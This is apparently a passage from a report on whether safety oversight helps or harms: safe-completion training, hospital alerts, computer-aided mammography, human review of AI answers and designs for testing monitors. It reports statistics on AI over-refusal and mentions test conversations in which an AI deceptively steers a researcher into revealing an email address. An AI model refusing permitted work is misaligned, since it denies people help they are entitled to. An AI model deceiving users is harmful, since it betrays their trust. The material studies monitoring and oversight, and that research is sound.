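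OpenAI's approach, safe completions, trains the model to judge whether its answer would be dangerous instead of whether the user seems malicious. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give each answer a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1. The reward during training is

reward = h × s

A detailed answer that seriously breaks the safety rules gets no reward because s is 0. A bare refusal is safe but gets little reward because h is low. The model does best by giving as much help as the rules allow, which might mean a general explanation without operational details.

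OpenAI trained two versions of a model that differed only in whether they used refusal training or safe completions. Human reviewers judged 90% of the safe-completion answers to be safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-training answers, so harmful answers did not increase overall. Reviewers found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-training answer more helpful in 30%. In automated grading, safe completions did slightly worse on openly malicious requests about illegal acts, though Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably less severe.

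These results don't establish how much the method reduces over-refusal. In the automated grading, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale for malicious requests, but only slightly for harmless ones. Much of the gain came from replacing flat refusals with safety advice and alternatives. The experiment also didn't include a version without safety training, so it compares one safeguard with another.

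Safe completions can give some professionals less help. OpenAI's older model o3 fully answered a technical question about igniting fireworks from a distance, but refused the same question in blunter words. GPT-5, trained with safe completions, withheld the figures and suggested consulting safety standards and the manufacturer. GPT-5's approach is more consistent, but a licensed fireworks technician who asked the technical question would have got more help from o3.

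Professionals who need the details may be better served by verified access, in which the developer checks who they are and loosens the restrictions on their account, as Anthropic does for some users of its Mythos models. Campbell and colleagues argue that models should be able to take authorisation into account, since it is explicit and auditable in real security work. A verified account is much harder to fake than a claim in a prompt. But verified access won't help people who can't get approval, which may include students and small organisations, and attackers could get the same access by stealing accounts. None of these studies tested whether verified access gives defenders more help without also helping attackers.

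## Hospital alerts tested in randomised trials

Few chatbot studies follow people after a refusal, but hospitals routinely record whether patients recover or die. Researchers have used these records to test alerts that warn staff about a patient's condition or a risky prescription. In some trials, a computer randomly turns the alert on or off, so researchers can compare how patients fare with and without it. These alerts oversee doctors and nurses rather than AI systems, and many follow simple rules, but they raise alarms and block actions much as AI monitors and guardrails do.

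### An alert for kidney injury

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function. It often causes no symptoms, and doctors document fewer than half of cases. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tested a pop-up that alerted doctors when a patient had the condition. The pop-up linked to a list of low-risk tests but didn't recommend treatment for the individual patient.

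The trial included 6,030 adults in six US hospitals. When a patient's blood tests met the definition of kidney injury, the records software randomly either showed staff an alert or logged it silently, as in shadow mode. The main outcome was whether, within 14 days, the injury worsened or the patient needed dialysis or died.

This happened to 21.3% of patients with alerts and 20.9% of those without, a difference that could easily be chance. The overall death rates were equal, but they hid a large difference between hospitals:

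| | Deaths with alerts | Deaths without alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Four teaching hospitals | 213 of 2,680 (7.9%) | 232 of 2,585 (9.0%) |
| Two non-teaching hospitals | 59 of 379 (15.6%) | 33 of 386 (8.6%) |
| All six | 272 of 3,059 (8.9%) | 265 of 2,971 (8.9%) |

Patients with alerts had about 27 more deaths in the non-teaching hospitals, and about 28 fewer in the teaching hospitals, than if they had died at the same rate as patients without alerts. These differences almost cancel out, though the one in the teaching hospitals could easily be chance.

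### Did the alerts cause the extra deaths?

The difference in deaths at the non-teaching hospitals had a p-value of 0.003. The death rate without alerts also matched the 8.6% recorded there two years before the trial, so it doesn't seem to have been unusually low by chance.

But this is a subgroup result, and researchers who look at enough subgroups will find large differences by chance. Wilson and colleagues had planned to compare hospitals before either of these two joined, but they grouped the hospitals by teaching status only after seeing the results. There are 15 ways to pick two hospitals out of six, and correcting for 15 comparisons raises the p-value to about 0.045. The researchers also looked at other outcomes. Adjusting for patients' health at the start reduced the estimated relative risk of death from 1.82 to 1.58 (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 2.31).

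The harm is therefore plausible but unproven. Wilson and colleagues say these results can only suggest hypotheses, but they also write that the assumption of minimal risk "proved incorrect", a stronger claim than their evidence supports.

The researchers couldn't find a cause for the extra deaths. Medication, visits from kidney specialists and the number of other alerts didn't explain them. Neither did intravenous fluids, which can be dangerous in excess and which doctors across all six hospitals ordered for 38.4% of patients with alerts and 34.8% of those without. The team also reviewed every trial death in the two hospitals. Wilson's account, *The challenge of minimal risk in e-alert trials* (2021), says that the patients had died of common causes such as heart failure, cancer and sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection).

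Another possible explanation is that the alerts distracted doctors from more urgent problems or pushed them into unnecessary treatment, and that larger hospitals had better systems for catching the resulting mistakes. In Coons (2021), *Researchers and IRBs Reconsider Minimal Risk After Trial Results*, Wilson notes that a helpful alert would probably work by prompting different actions for different patients, and a harmful one might too. The lack of a single cause is therefore only weak evidence that the alerts were safe.

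### More specific kidney alerts

*A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023) tested the next version of the alert on 5,060 patients in four teaching hospitals. This version named drugs that might be affecting the patient's kidneys and linked to the page for stopping them.

Doctors stopped at least one of these drugs for 61.1% of patients with alerts and 55.9% of those without. The injury worsened, or the patient needed dialysis or died, in 23.1% of cases with alerts and 25.3% of those without. The difference could be a small benefit or chance (p = 0.09). Among patients taking a common type of acid-reducing drug, the rates of these outcomes were 27% with alerts and 31% without. Stopping the drug seemed to account for only about a tenth of this apparent benefit, and the subgroup result needs as much caution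 as an unfavourable one would.

Adding recommended treatment steps to alerts hasn't reliably helped either. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested the two together in a randomised trial of 2,208 patients. Care changed, but outcomes didn't improve. *Care Bundle for Acute Kidney Injury in Cardiac Patients*, a similar trial with 200 heart patients, found no difference in its main measure of kidney function.

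*Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients. Alerts were associated with less worsening of the injury and more dialysis, but not with fewer deaths. One likely reason for these modest results is that kidney injury has many causes and few proven treatments, so even an accurate warning may lead to few recoveries.

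### A block that delayed needed drugs

In 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania published a trial of a much more forceful alert. It was designed to stop doctors from combining warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with an antibiotic that makes bleeding more likely in people taking warfarin. Doctors often ignored ordinary warnings about drug combinations, so the researchers built what they called a "nearly hard stop". According to Penn Medicine, it blocked the order unless the doctor certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs.

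The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to the new block or to the existing system, in which a pharmacist warned them. The desired response was not reordering the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians responded this way to 57.2% of alerts with the block (111 of 194) and 13.5% without it (20 of 148).

After six months, the university's ethics board stopped the trial because the block had delayed treatment that four patients needed. Two had waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*, in International Business Times, reports delays of up to three days. According to Penn Medicine, none of the four was harmed. The board had at first rejected the trial because it thought the block would so obviously work that denying it to the comparison group would be unethical.

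The block succeeded on its target measure, but the result was the same whether a doctor avoided a dangerous combination or gave up on a necessary drug, so a patient who went three days without needed treatment would have counted as a success.

Whether the block did more harm than good is less clear. Taken at face value, it prevented about 85 more orders in 194 alerts than the pharmacists' warnings would have, or about 21 for each delay. If a serious bleed is ten times as bad as a delay, the block breaks even when about one in 210 of those orders would have led to such a bleed. The main measure didn't count bleeds. Stopping the trial protected patients from further delays but left this question open. The trial compared the block with another safeguard, so it couldn't show whether the block was better than no oversight.

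Most research on prescribing alerts is more favourable. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025) reviewed 69 studies, and almost all reported better prescribing. Most of the studies that measured patient outcomes also reported a benefit. However, in one study, surgical infections rose after hospital staff began receiving an alert meant to shorten antibiotic treatment around heart surgery.

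### Nurses who screen the alerts

Alerts don't have to interrupt the people treating the patient. In *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, Escobar and colleagues (2020) studied an alert system at 19 Kaiser Permanente hospitals in California. The system raises an alert when a patient's predicted risk of becoming much sicker within the next 12 hours reaches 8%.

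A nurse working remotely reviews the patient's records first. If the alert seems justified, the remote nurse contacts a rapid-response nurse at the hospital, who assesses the patient and calls the doctor. The rapid-response nurses have no regular patients, so they have time to respond.

Escobar and colleagues compared patients who triggered alerts with patients who would have triggered them at hospitals that didn't yet have the system. Within 30 days of the real or hypothetical alert, 15.8% of patients had died at hospitals with the system and 20.4% at hospitals without it. After adjustment for differences between the patients and for trends over time, the risk of death was 16% lower with the system (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%).

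They also checked the patients who hadn't triggered an alert. Staff could have given these patients less attention while attending to flagged ones, or taken the absence of an alert as a sign that they were fine. These patients' risk of death was about the same with and without the system (relative risk 0.97, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.02).

This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. Kaiser used practical criteria to choose the order in which most hospitals started, and the comparison group included patients from the year before the first hospital began. Escobar and colleagues couldn't identify which changes in care had reduced deaths, and they accept that a wider change in hospital culture might explain the improvement. They also cite a smaller randomised trial in which alerts to a rapid-response team shortened hospital stays but didn't reduce deaths.

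The prediction model was only moderately good, catching 49% of deteriorations at the chosen threshold. By contrast, the review *Predicting Patient Deterioration* describes a 2013 randomised trial in which alerts were highly specific for death and transfer to intensive care, but sending them to the nurse manager made no difference to either outcome.

### Recent trials of AI-based warnings

The most impressive recent result comes from CONCERN, an AI system that looks for signs of worry in nurses' records, such as extra checks and notes. It displays a green, yellow or red icon beside each patient's name, without interrupting anyone. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues randomly assigned 74 hospital units to show the icon or not, in a trial covering 60,893 hospital stays (*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, 2024). *Nature Medicine* published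 the results in April 2025.

NEJM Journal Watch gives death rates of 0.55% with the icon and 0.95% without it. But 12 of the 21 intensive care units happened to be in the group without the icon, which inflates the raw difference. After adjustment for intensive care and other factors, the risk of death was 36% lower with the icon (95% confidence interval 22% to 47%).

Even this figure may exaggerate the benefit. The analysis counted a death only if it was the patient's first serious event, so it left out the deaths of patients who had first been moved unexpectedly to intensive care. These unexpected transfers were 25% more likely with the icon, so the analysis could have left out more deaths in that group.

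The choice of outcome also matters. If the trial had counted every unplanned transfer to intensive care as a failure, the extra transfers would have made CONCERN look harmful, although moving patients there sooner may be how it saved lives.

Other recent studies have weaker comparisons. Researchers at the health system RWJBarnabas reported on alerts that go straight to rapid-response teams. Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, says the alerts reduced deaths by 18%, but Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, reports only an association.

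*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (2026) compared two groups of patients, all of whom had triggered an alert. Those whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours formed the "guided" group, and the rest counted as "usual care". The study reported about half as many arrests in the guided group. But a patient whose heart stopped before anyone could respond would be counted in the usual care group, so even a useless alert could look beneficial.

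*Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is a plan for a better test of such a system. In its stepped-wedge design, sites start using the alert in a random order and provide comparison data until they do.

The alerts that seem to have helped usually reached someone who could act when an effective treatment was available. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026), a review, describes a randomised trial of 598 sepsis patients in which a warning also notified a pharmacist. The typical wait for antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and patients spent more days alive and out of hospital. But the trials differ in many ways, and the kidney trials show that adding treatment steps doesn't guarantee success. Testing the same warning with different delivery methods would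 show more clearly how much delivery matters.

### How the trials could detect harm

Wilson and colleagues' second kidney trial, run during the COVID-19 pandemic, shows why randomisation matters. Among similar patients in earlier records, 16.8% got worse, needed dialysis or died. With the new alert, the figure was 23.1%, so a before-and-after comparison would have made the alert look very harmful. But patients randomly assigned to no alert did slightly worse, at 25.3%.

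In the first kidney trial, doctors recorded the diagnosis for 70% of patients with alerts and 63% without, an apparent improvement. The researchers saw the possible harm only when they counted deaths and separated the results by hospital. Randomisation would have revealed little if they had measured only whether doctors noticed the alerts.

An outside safety board monitored that trial. The guidelines called for stopping if an interim analysis showed harm with a p-value of 0.005 or less. But the formal interim analysis came before the two non-teaching hospitals joined, and none of the board's analyses separated the hospitals. By the end, the difference in deaths at those two hospitals would have met the threshold, and the difference in the main outcome (p = 0.006) would have narrowly missed it. A stopping rule therefore has to specify which outcomes and sites the board will examine, and when.

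The researchers planned to start the second trial in the teaching hospitals and check for harm before expanding to the non-teaching hospitals, which would have a separate safety check. The first check found no sign of harm, but the ethics board still refused to let the trial expand. The refusal protected patients at the non-teaching hospitals from a possible risk but left the new alert untested where the old one had seemed most dangerous. Wilson notes that hospitals can nevertheless introduce alerts in ordinary care with no real oversight.

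## Computer-aided mammography and automation bias

In 1998, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks possible signs of cancer on mammograms (breast X-rays) to point out what radiologists have missed. The FDA required radiologists to read each mammogram before looking at CAD's marks. According to the review *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, they also had to keep any suspicious finding of their own, even if CAD hadn't marked it. A radiologist who followed these rules might recall a healthy woman for more tests because of a false mark, but CAD could not cause that radiologist to miss a cancer.

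Early tests were encouraging. In one that the review describes, CAD increased the number of cancers found by 19.5%, while the share of women recalled rose from 6.5% to 7.7%. The radiologists rejected 97.4% of CAD's marks.

Other tests used sets of mammograms with far more cancers than usual. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 old mammograms that had passed as normal, 31 of them from women who developed cancer before their next screening. With CAD, the radiologists identified the cancer in 42.1% of readings instead of 32.2%, but they also recalled 23.9% of the healthy women instead of 16.9%. About a quarter of the mammograms came from women with cancer, while in ordinary screening roughly 5 in 1,000 women have it. If CAD changed the percentages by the same amount in ordinary screening, it would find one more cancer in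 every 2,000 women and recall about 140 more healthy women.

### CAD in ordinary clinics

Medicare began paying extra for CAD in 2002, and its use with digital screening mammograms in the US rose from 5% in 2003 to 83% in 2012, according to *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings*. Enthusiasm faded as researchers studied ordinary clinics. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* recounts that Fenton and colleagues, who published their results in 2007, found that radiologists read mammograms less accurately with CAD. The study covered 43 facilities, seven of which adopted CAD between 1998 and 2002. These are the results at those seven:

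| Per 1,000 mammograms | Before CAD | With CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 101 | 132 |
| Biopsies | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers found | 4.15 | 4.20 |

Sensitivity, the share of cancers that the radiologists caught, rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but this could be chance, because only 156 of the women screened with CAD had cancer. Fenton and colleagues estimated that, if the rise was real, CAD led to about 157 recalls and 15 biopsies for each extra cancer found. The doctor in the earlier example of decision curve analysis, who would do at most ten biopsies to find one cancer, would reject that tradeoff, though someone who gave a missed cancer more weight might accept it.

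The clinics chose whether to adopt CAD, so something else may have changed at the same time. Many of the extra cancers may also have been less dangerous. The share of detected cancers that were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never spread, rose from 28% to 37%.

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) compared 495,818 mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it. Radiologists caught 85.3% of cancers with CAD and 87.3% without it. They correctly cleared 91.6% of healthy women with CAD and 91.4% without it, and found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms in both groups. By these figures CAD was useless rather than harmful, but it cost over $400 million a year. Fenton's commentary on the study, *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*, urged Congress to stop paying for it.

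### AI in place of a second reader

The best evidence on newer systems comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of 105,915 women in Sweden. In the AI group, software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists based on the estimated risk, and helped them look for cancer. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI, as is normal in Sweden.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* summarises earlier results, in which screening found 29% more cancers with 44% less reading work and no increase in false positives. Finding more cancers doesn't prove that women benefit, since some would never have caused harm. The final results therefore count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one. These are often aggressive, and ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in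 fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports estimates that 20 to 30% were already visible on the previous mammogram.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. News reports described this as a 12% reduction, but the rates correspond to only about 82 and 93 cancers, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a third fewer to a fifth more. The trial was designed to check that AI-supported screening was not much worse, and the results met that standard. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, though finding extra harmless cancers would also raise sensitivity. In both groups, radiologists correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women.

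MASAI had no group in which a single radiologist worked without AI, so it can't show how much the software contributed or how much the second radiologist had been adding. The baseline matters because even older CAD looked like a reasonable replacement for a second reader. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008) reports a trial of 31,057 women in England, most of whose mammograms were read both ways. One reader with CAD found 87.2% of the cancers and two readers found 87.7%, although the reader with CAD recalled slightly more women. In the US, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, clinics added CAD without removing a reader, so it saved no reading time to offset its false alarms.

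England's National Health Service has just begun a larger trial, EDITH, and is recruiting nearly 700,000 women for it. The trial will run for three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

### How a second check can make people miss things

One of Lehman and colleagues' results suggests that CAD may have made radiologists worse at finding cancer, rather than merely failing to help. Of the 271 radiologists, 107 read some mammograms with CAD and some without it. They caught 83.3% of cancers with CAD and 89.6% without it. At the usual rate of cancer, that is about one more missed cancer for every 3,000 women screened with CAD.

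This should be impossible if radiologists always read the mammogram first and stick to their own suspicions. CAD may not have caused the difference, since radiologists might have used it for harder cases, and Lehman and colleagues warn against relying on results from a subgroup. But the difference could also result from automation bias, people's tendency to rely on a machine instead of checking for themselves.

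Automation bias can lead a radiologist to recall a patient unnecessarily because of a false mark, which is an error of commission. It can also lead a radiologist to treat the absence of a mark as an all-clear and dismiss a real tumour, which is an error of omission. Lehman and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists were less likely to report certain visible tumours when CAD had not marked them. A radiologist who expects the software to catch mistakes may also search less carefully from the start.

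Omission is particularly dangerous when the software misses many cancers. In the test with 19 radiologists, CAD marked the site of the cancer in only 16 of 31 cases, so the radiologists had little reason to search an unmarked mammogram less carefully.

### Experiments with planted wrong advice

Researchers can study automation bias more directly by planting wrong advice, much as Anthropic planted dangerous commands for its testers.

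Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. After ten mammograms with correct suggestions, they read 40 more, 12 of which came with wrong ones. The share they rated correctly depended heavily on the suggestion:

| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
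|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half right when the suggestion was wrong.

These figures compare good advice with bad advice, so they don't show whether the radiologists would have done better with no advice at all. That depends on how often the advice is right. Let c be the share of advice that is right, a the person's accuracy with right advice, w the accuracy with wrong advice and u the accuracy with none. Then

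accuracy with advice = c·a + (1 − c)·w

and the advice helps on average if

c > (u − w) / (a − w)

Suppose inexperienced radiologists would rate 65% of the mammograms correctly on their own and very experienced ones 75% (both figures are invented). The advice would have to be right at least 75% of the time to help the inexperienced radiologists and 80% of the time to help the very experienced ones. The threshold is higher for the very experienced radiologists because they have less to gain from good advice, even though they resist bad advice better.

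Warning people about automation bias doesn't remove it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. The doctors worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT, which was sound throughout for one group and contained deliberate errors in three cases for the other. Average diagnostic scores were 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice. If the whole difference came from the three flawed cases, scores on those were about 23 points lower. Like the radiology experiment, the trial had no group without AI, and real advice is unlikely to be wrong half the time, so the trial measures the doctors' vulnerability to errors and not the net effect of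 giving them ChatGPT.

### When a person checks the AI

With CAD, the software checks the radiologist's reading, so the no-intervention baseline is the radiologist alone. When a person reviews an AI system's answers, the baseline is the AI alone.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of review as part of research on scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. They gave each of 192 people four two-choice questions drawn from law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. People answered each question alone, discussed it with GPT-3.5 and then answered again. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. Its first answer was right for three of each person's four questions.

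People scored 55% alone and 71% after talking to the model, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the model's first answers. Judging by the published figures, people corrected 72 of the model's 192 wrong answers and rejected about 103 of its 576 right ones.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found something similar with a newer model, GPT-5-mini. Their 1,886 questions covered general knowledge, reading, reasoning and spotting deceptive AI behaviour. More than 420 people answered without seeing the model's answers, though they could use the internet and other AI tools. On the main test questions, their majority vote was right 49.9% of the time and the model was right 68.9% of the time.

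The researchers then showed other people the model's two likeliest answers, with explanations, for questions on which it was unsure. Individual accuracy on 122 of these questions rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, but the model alone scored 37.7%. Treating the person as a check on the AI gives these rates for the two experiments:

| | Recchia and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI's failure rate | 25% | 62% |
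| Recovery rate | 38% | 25% |
| Disruption rate | 18% | 39% |
| Break-even failure rate | 32% | 61% |
| Net effect, compared with the AI alone | −4 points | +0.6 points |
| Net effect, compared with the person alone | +16 points | +10 points |

In both experiments, people did much better with the AI than without it, but little or no better than the AI alone. Xu and colleagues' reviewers matched the AI only because the researchers had picked questions that it usually got wrong.

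The recovery rates may overstate the reviewers' skill at correcting errors. In 20 of the 72 corrections in Recchia and colleagues' experiment, the model's replies to the reviewer supported the right answer, so asking the model again might have been enough. Reviewers found the right answer by catching contradictions or piecing together information from the model in only 40. Some of the disruptions may also have come from the model changing its answer.

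### How often people adopted wrong suggestions

Participants in Xu and colleagues' study adopted one of the model's suggestions 77% of the time when its main answer was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. When the main answer was wrong, participants who adopted a suggestion were right in 22% of cases, presumably because the model's second suggestion was sometimes correct, and those who rejected the suggestions were right in 29%. Seeing the suggestions raised accuracy by 17 points on questions the model had answered correctly and by only 5 points on those it had answered wrongly. The 5-point gain could be due to chance.

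Giving people more time doesn't necessarily help. In their other experiment, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to check GPT-4's answers to 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. The model was again right 75% of the time. The freelancers scored 74%, or 73% if they also had a list of AI-generated questions to look into. They spent up to 1,700 hours on research and did no better than if they had accepted every answer. After the research, they were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. They may have found support for some of its claims and concluded that the rest was right too.

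Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing the model's answers and scored 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 freelancers, though two others did very badly. The group was small and not randomly assigned, but its results raise the possibility that good researchers do better when they don't see the AI's answers.

Showing people both sides of a question is more promising. Half the participants in the first experiment read the model's arguments for each answer before talking to it. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the rest, and did better on the questions the model got wrong. The overall improvement was not statistically significant, and these participants still did no better than the model.

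### Sending people only the cases they can fix

A system could avoid most disruptions by asking people only about the answers they are likely to correct. Xu and colleagues found that people were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of questions, so asking people only those questions would have raised accuracy from 68.9% to about 78%. Selecting questions based on the model's and people's confidence raised it to only 69.3%, and the experiment was far too small to distinguish that gain from chance.

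Using the model's confidence to decide when to ask a person worked worst on the tests of deceptive behaviour, where oversight matters most. The model was as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones (an AUROC of about 0.5), so its confidence didn't indicate when a person was needed. However, people and the model detected different problems. In one set of conversations, people caught an AI system steering a researcher into revealing an email address, while the model was better at catching suspicious links. A system that chose reviewers by the type of threat might therefore do better, but nobody tested one.

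When a question is split badly, the parts may not address it at all. Xu and colleagues also had the model split each question into smaller parts and pass the difficult ones to people. This method got all 17 questions on the deception tests wrong. When an AI system gave gardening advice while behaving suspiciously, for example, the model produced questions about gardening, and nobody had to consider whether the AI was being deceptive.

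### Worse than the better of the two

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people and AI together did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone, but 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone.

The second result contradicts the claim, sometimes based on the first, that working with AI makes people worse. If a doctor is right 70% of the time, an AI system 80% and the two together 77%, giving the doctor the AI improves accuracy by 7 points, though the pair is still 3 points less accurate than the AI alone. Adding the doctor therefore reduces accuracy only if the AI could have been used alone.

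Choosing the better of the person and the AI after the experiment also favours the baseline, because a hospital has to choose before it knows the result. In a small experiment, luck helps decide which one scores higher, so the winner's score tends to be a little too high.

Results also varied widely around the average. As Recchia and colleagues describe, combining a person with an AI lowered performance when the AI was better than the person and raised it when the person was better. Combinations also tended to do worse on decisions and better on creating content. The experiments from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no clear effect in either direction. As AI systems improve, they will outperform people on more tasks, and it will be harder for routine human review to raise accuracy.

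### Laws that require a human overseer

Many laws nevertheless require people to oversee automated decisions. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to perform the required oversight. He also argued that the policies legitimise flawed systems, because a government can point to the human overseer as a safeguard instead of showing that the system is fit for use. When something goes wrong, the overseer may take the blame for a decision that officials or developers made.

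Whether such a requirement does harm depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose that caseworkers at a benefits office make mistakes on 10% of claims, an algorithm on 15%, and the algorithm with caseworkers checking it on 13%. If the office would have used the algorithm anyway, requiring a check prevents two mistakes per 100 claims. But if the office could not have justified using the algorithm without the check, caseworkers would have decided the claims alone, and the requirement adds three mistakes per 100. Green's argument applies to the second situation. He proposes that before adopting an algorithm, agencies should have to justify using one at all and show that any human oversight they rely on works.

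The European Union's AI Act addresses automation bias, but only lightly. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to override the system's output, stop the system, and remain aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output". These rules were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

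Knowing that an AI makes mistakes is a weak defence against being misled by it. Recchia and colleagues' participants knew that the model made mistakes, and the doctors in Pakistan had trained for 20 hours, but wrong answers still misled many of them. A company could train its overseers about automation bias without making them any better at catching errors. Testing how many wrong outputs they correct, and how many right ones they spoil, would better show whether the oversight works.

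Defenders of human review can reply that it serves purposes besides accuracy. Someone who loses a benefit or a job may want a person to explain the decision, hear an objection and take responsibility. European data protection law gives people the right to contest certain fully automated decisions and to have a human intervene. A review after an objection may also be more accurate than a routine check, because the person affected can supply facts the system lacked, such as a missing payslip.

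This reply is a good reason to have an appeals process, but a weaker reason to make an employee approve every output. An employee who approves hundreds of decisions a day, like a programmer clicking through permission prompts, can't explain or answer for each of them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* warns that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do it. A reviewer can provide accountability only with enough time and information to disagree with the system, and the authority to change the result.

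## How to design a test that can detect harmful oversight

Finding out how many wrong outputs an overseer corrects, and how many right ones it spoils, takes a carefully designed test. The main tests of the eight kinds of oversight covered so far used very different baselines, and each missed something important:

| Layer | Baseline | Outcome measured | What the design could not show |
|---|---|---|---|
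| Critic tested by Vasudev and colleagues | Same agents and tasks, no critic | Tasks completed | How many changed outcomes were chance |
| Models that review code | Labels saying which programs are correct | Correct programs rejected | What developers would do after a rejection |
| Guardrails tested by Dai and Wang | Same tasks, no guardrails | Unsafe behaviour and completed work | The effect on ordinary tasks |
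| Permission prompts tested by Anthropic | Planted commands that would otherwise run | Dangerous commands blocked | False alarms, and whether prompts encourage risks |
| Classifiers on Fable 5 | Mythos, the same model with fewer safeguards | Scores on coding tasks | Attacks prevented, and what blocked users did next |
| Refusal training | Usually none (matched prompts or other models instead) | Harmless prompts refused | What people did after a refusal |
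| Kidney alerts | Random patients whose alerts staff never saw | Worse injury, dialysis or death | Whether alerts caused the extra deaths at two hospitals |
| Computer-aided mammography | Mammograms read without it | Cancers found and healthy women recalled | Whether something else caused the differences |

### Five designs, from reruns to trials

The quickest test is a paired rerun, which software makes possible. The team runs each task with and without the layer, from the same starting point, and counts the changed outcomes. It should also repeat the runs without the layer to see how often outcomes change by chance, and interrupt some runs at random to see the effect of any interruption. Reruns can also show which part of a layer needs repair. When Dai and Wang sorted their results by guardrail group, most of the adverse effects came from two of the five groups, reporting and task understanding.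 But reruns can't show how people would react to the layer, and they don't work for irreversible actions.

Shadow mode, in which the oversight layer records verdicts without acting on them, can rule out a bad layer before launch. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks and fails 100 of them, and a monitor in shadow mode flags 70 of the failures and 90 of the successes. If every flag would have ended the run, the monitor would have spoiled 90 successes and prevented at most 70 failures. The team can reject it if a spoiled success counts as much as a prevented failure. Shadow mode is less useful if a flag would lead to a warning or a human review, because the test doesn't show how well those would work. The new layer also doesn't protect users during the test, so shadow mode suits low-risk products and those with another safeguard.

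Once a layer is live, a team can estimate its net effect with a random hold-out, switching the layer off for a random share of cases and comparing average outcomes. Each case is observed either with the layer or without it, so the hold-out can only put limits on the number of disruptions. It also has to be large enough to give a precise estimate. If a company holds out 1% of 100,000 cases and 10% of those fail, the margin of error on that failure rate is about 1.9 points either way, however many cases are in the other group.

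Some layers of oversight can't be switched on and off from case to case. For example, reviewers who use a new monitor in the morning will still remember in the afternoon what they learned from it. A company can instead use a staged rollout, introducing the monitor to one office at a time in random order and comparing offices that have it with offices still waiting. Every office gets the monitor eventually, which may make managers more willing to take part. But other things change during a rollout, such as the AI model, so the analysis should compare offices over the same weeks. A rollout to four offices also gives only four independent units, no matter how many cases each one handles.

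A full randomised trial keeps a comparison group without the oversight layer until the trial ends. It is usually the slowest and most expensive design, but it can reveal effects that take months to appear. Most teams should start with reruns and use the slower designs for effects that reruns can't detect.

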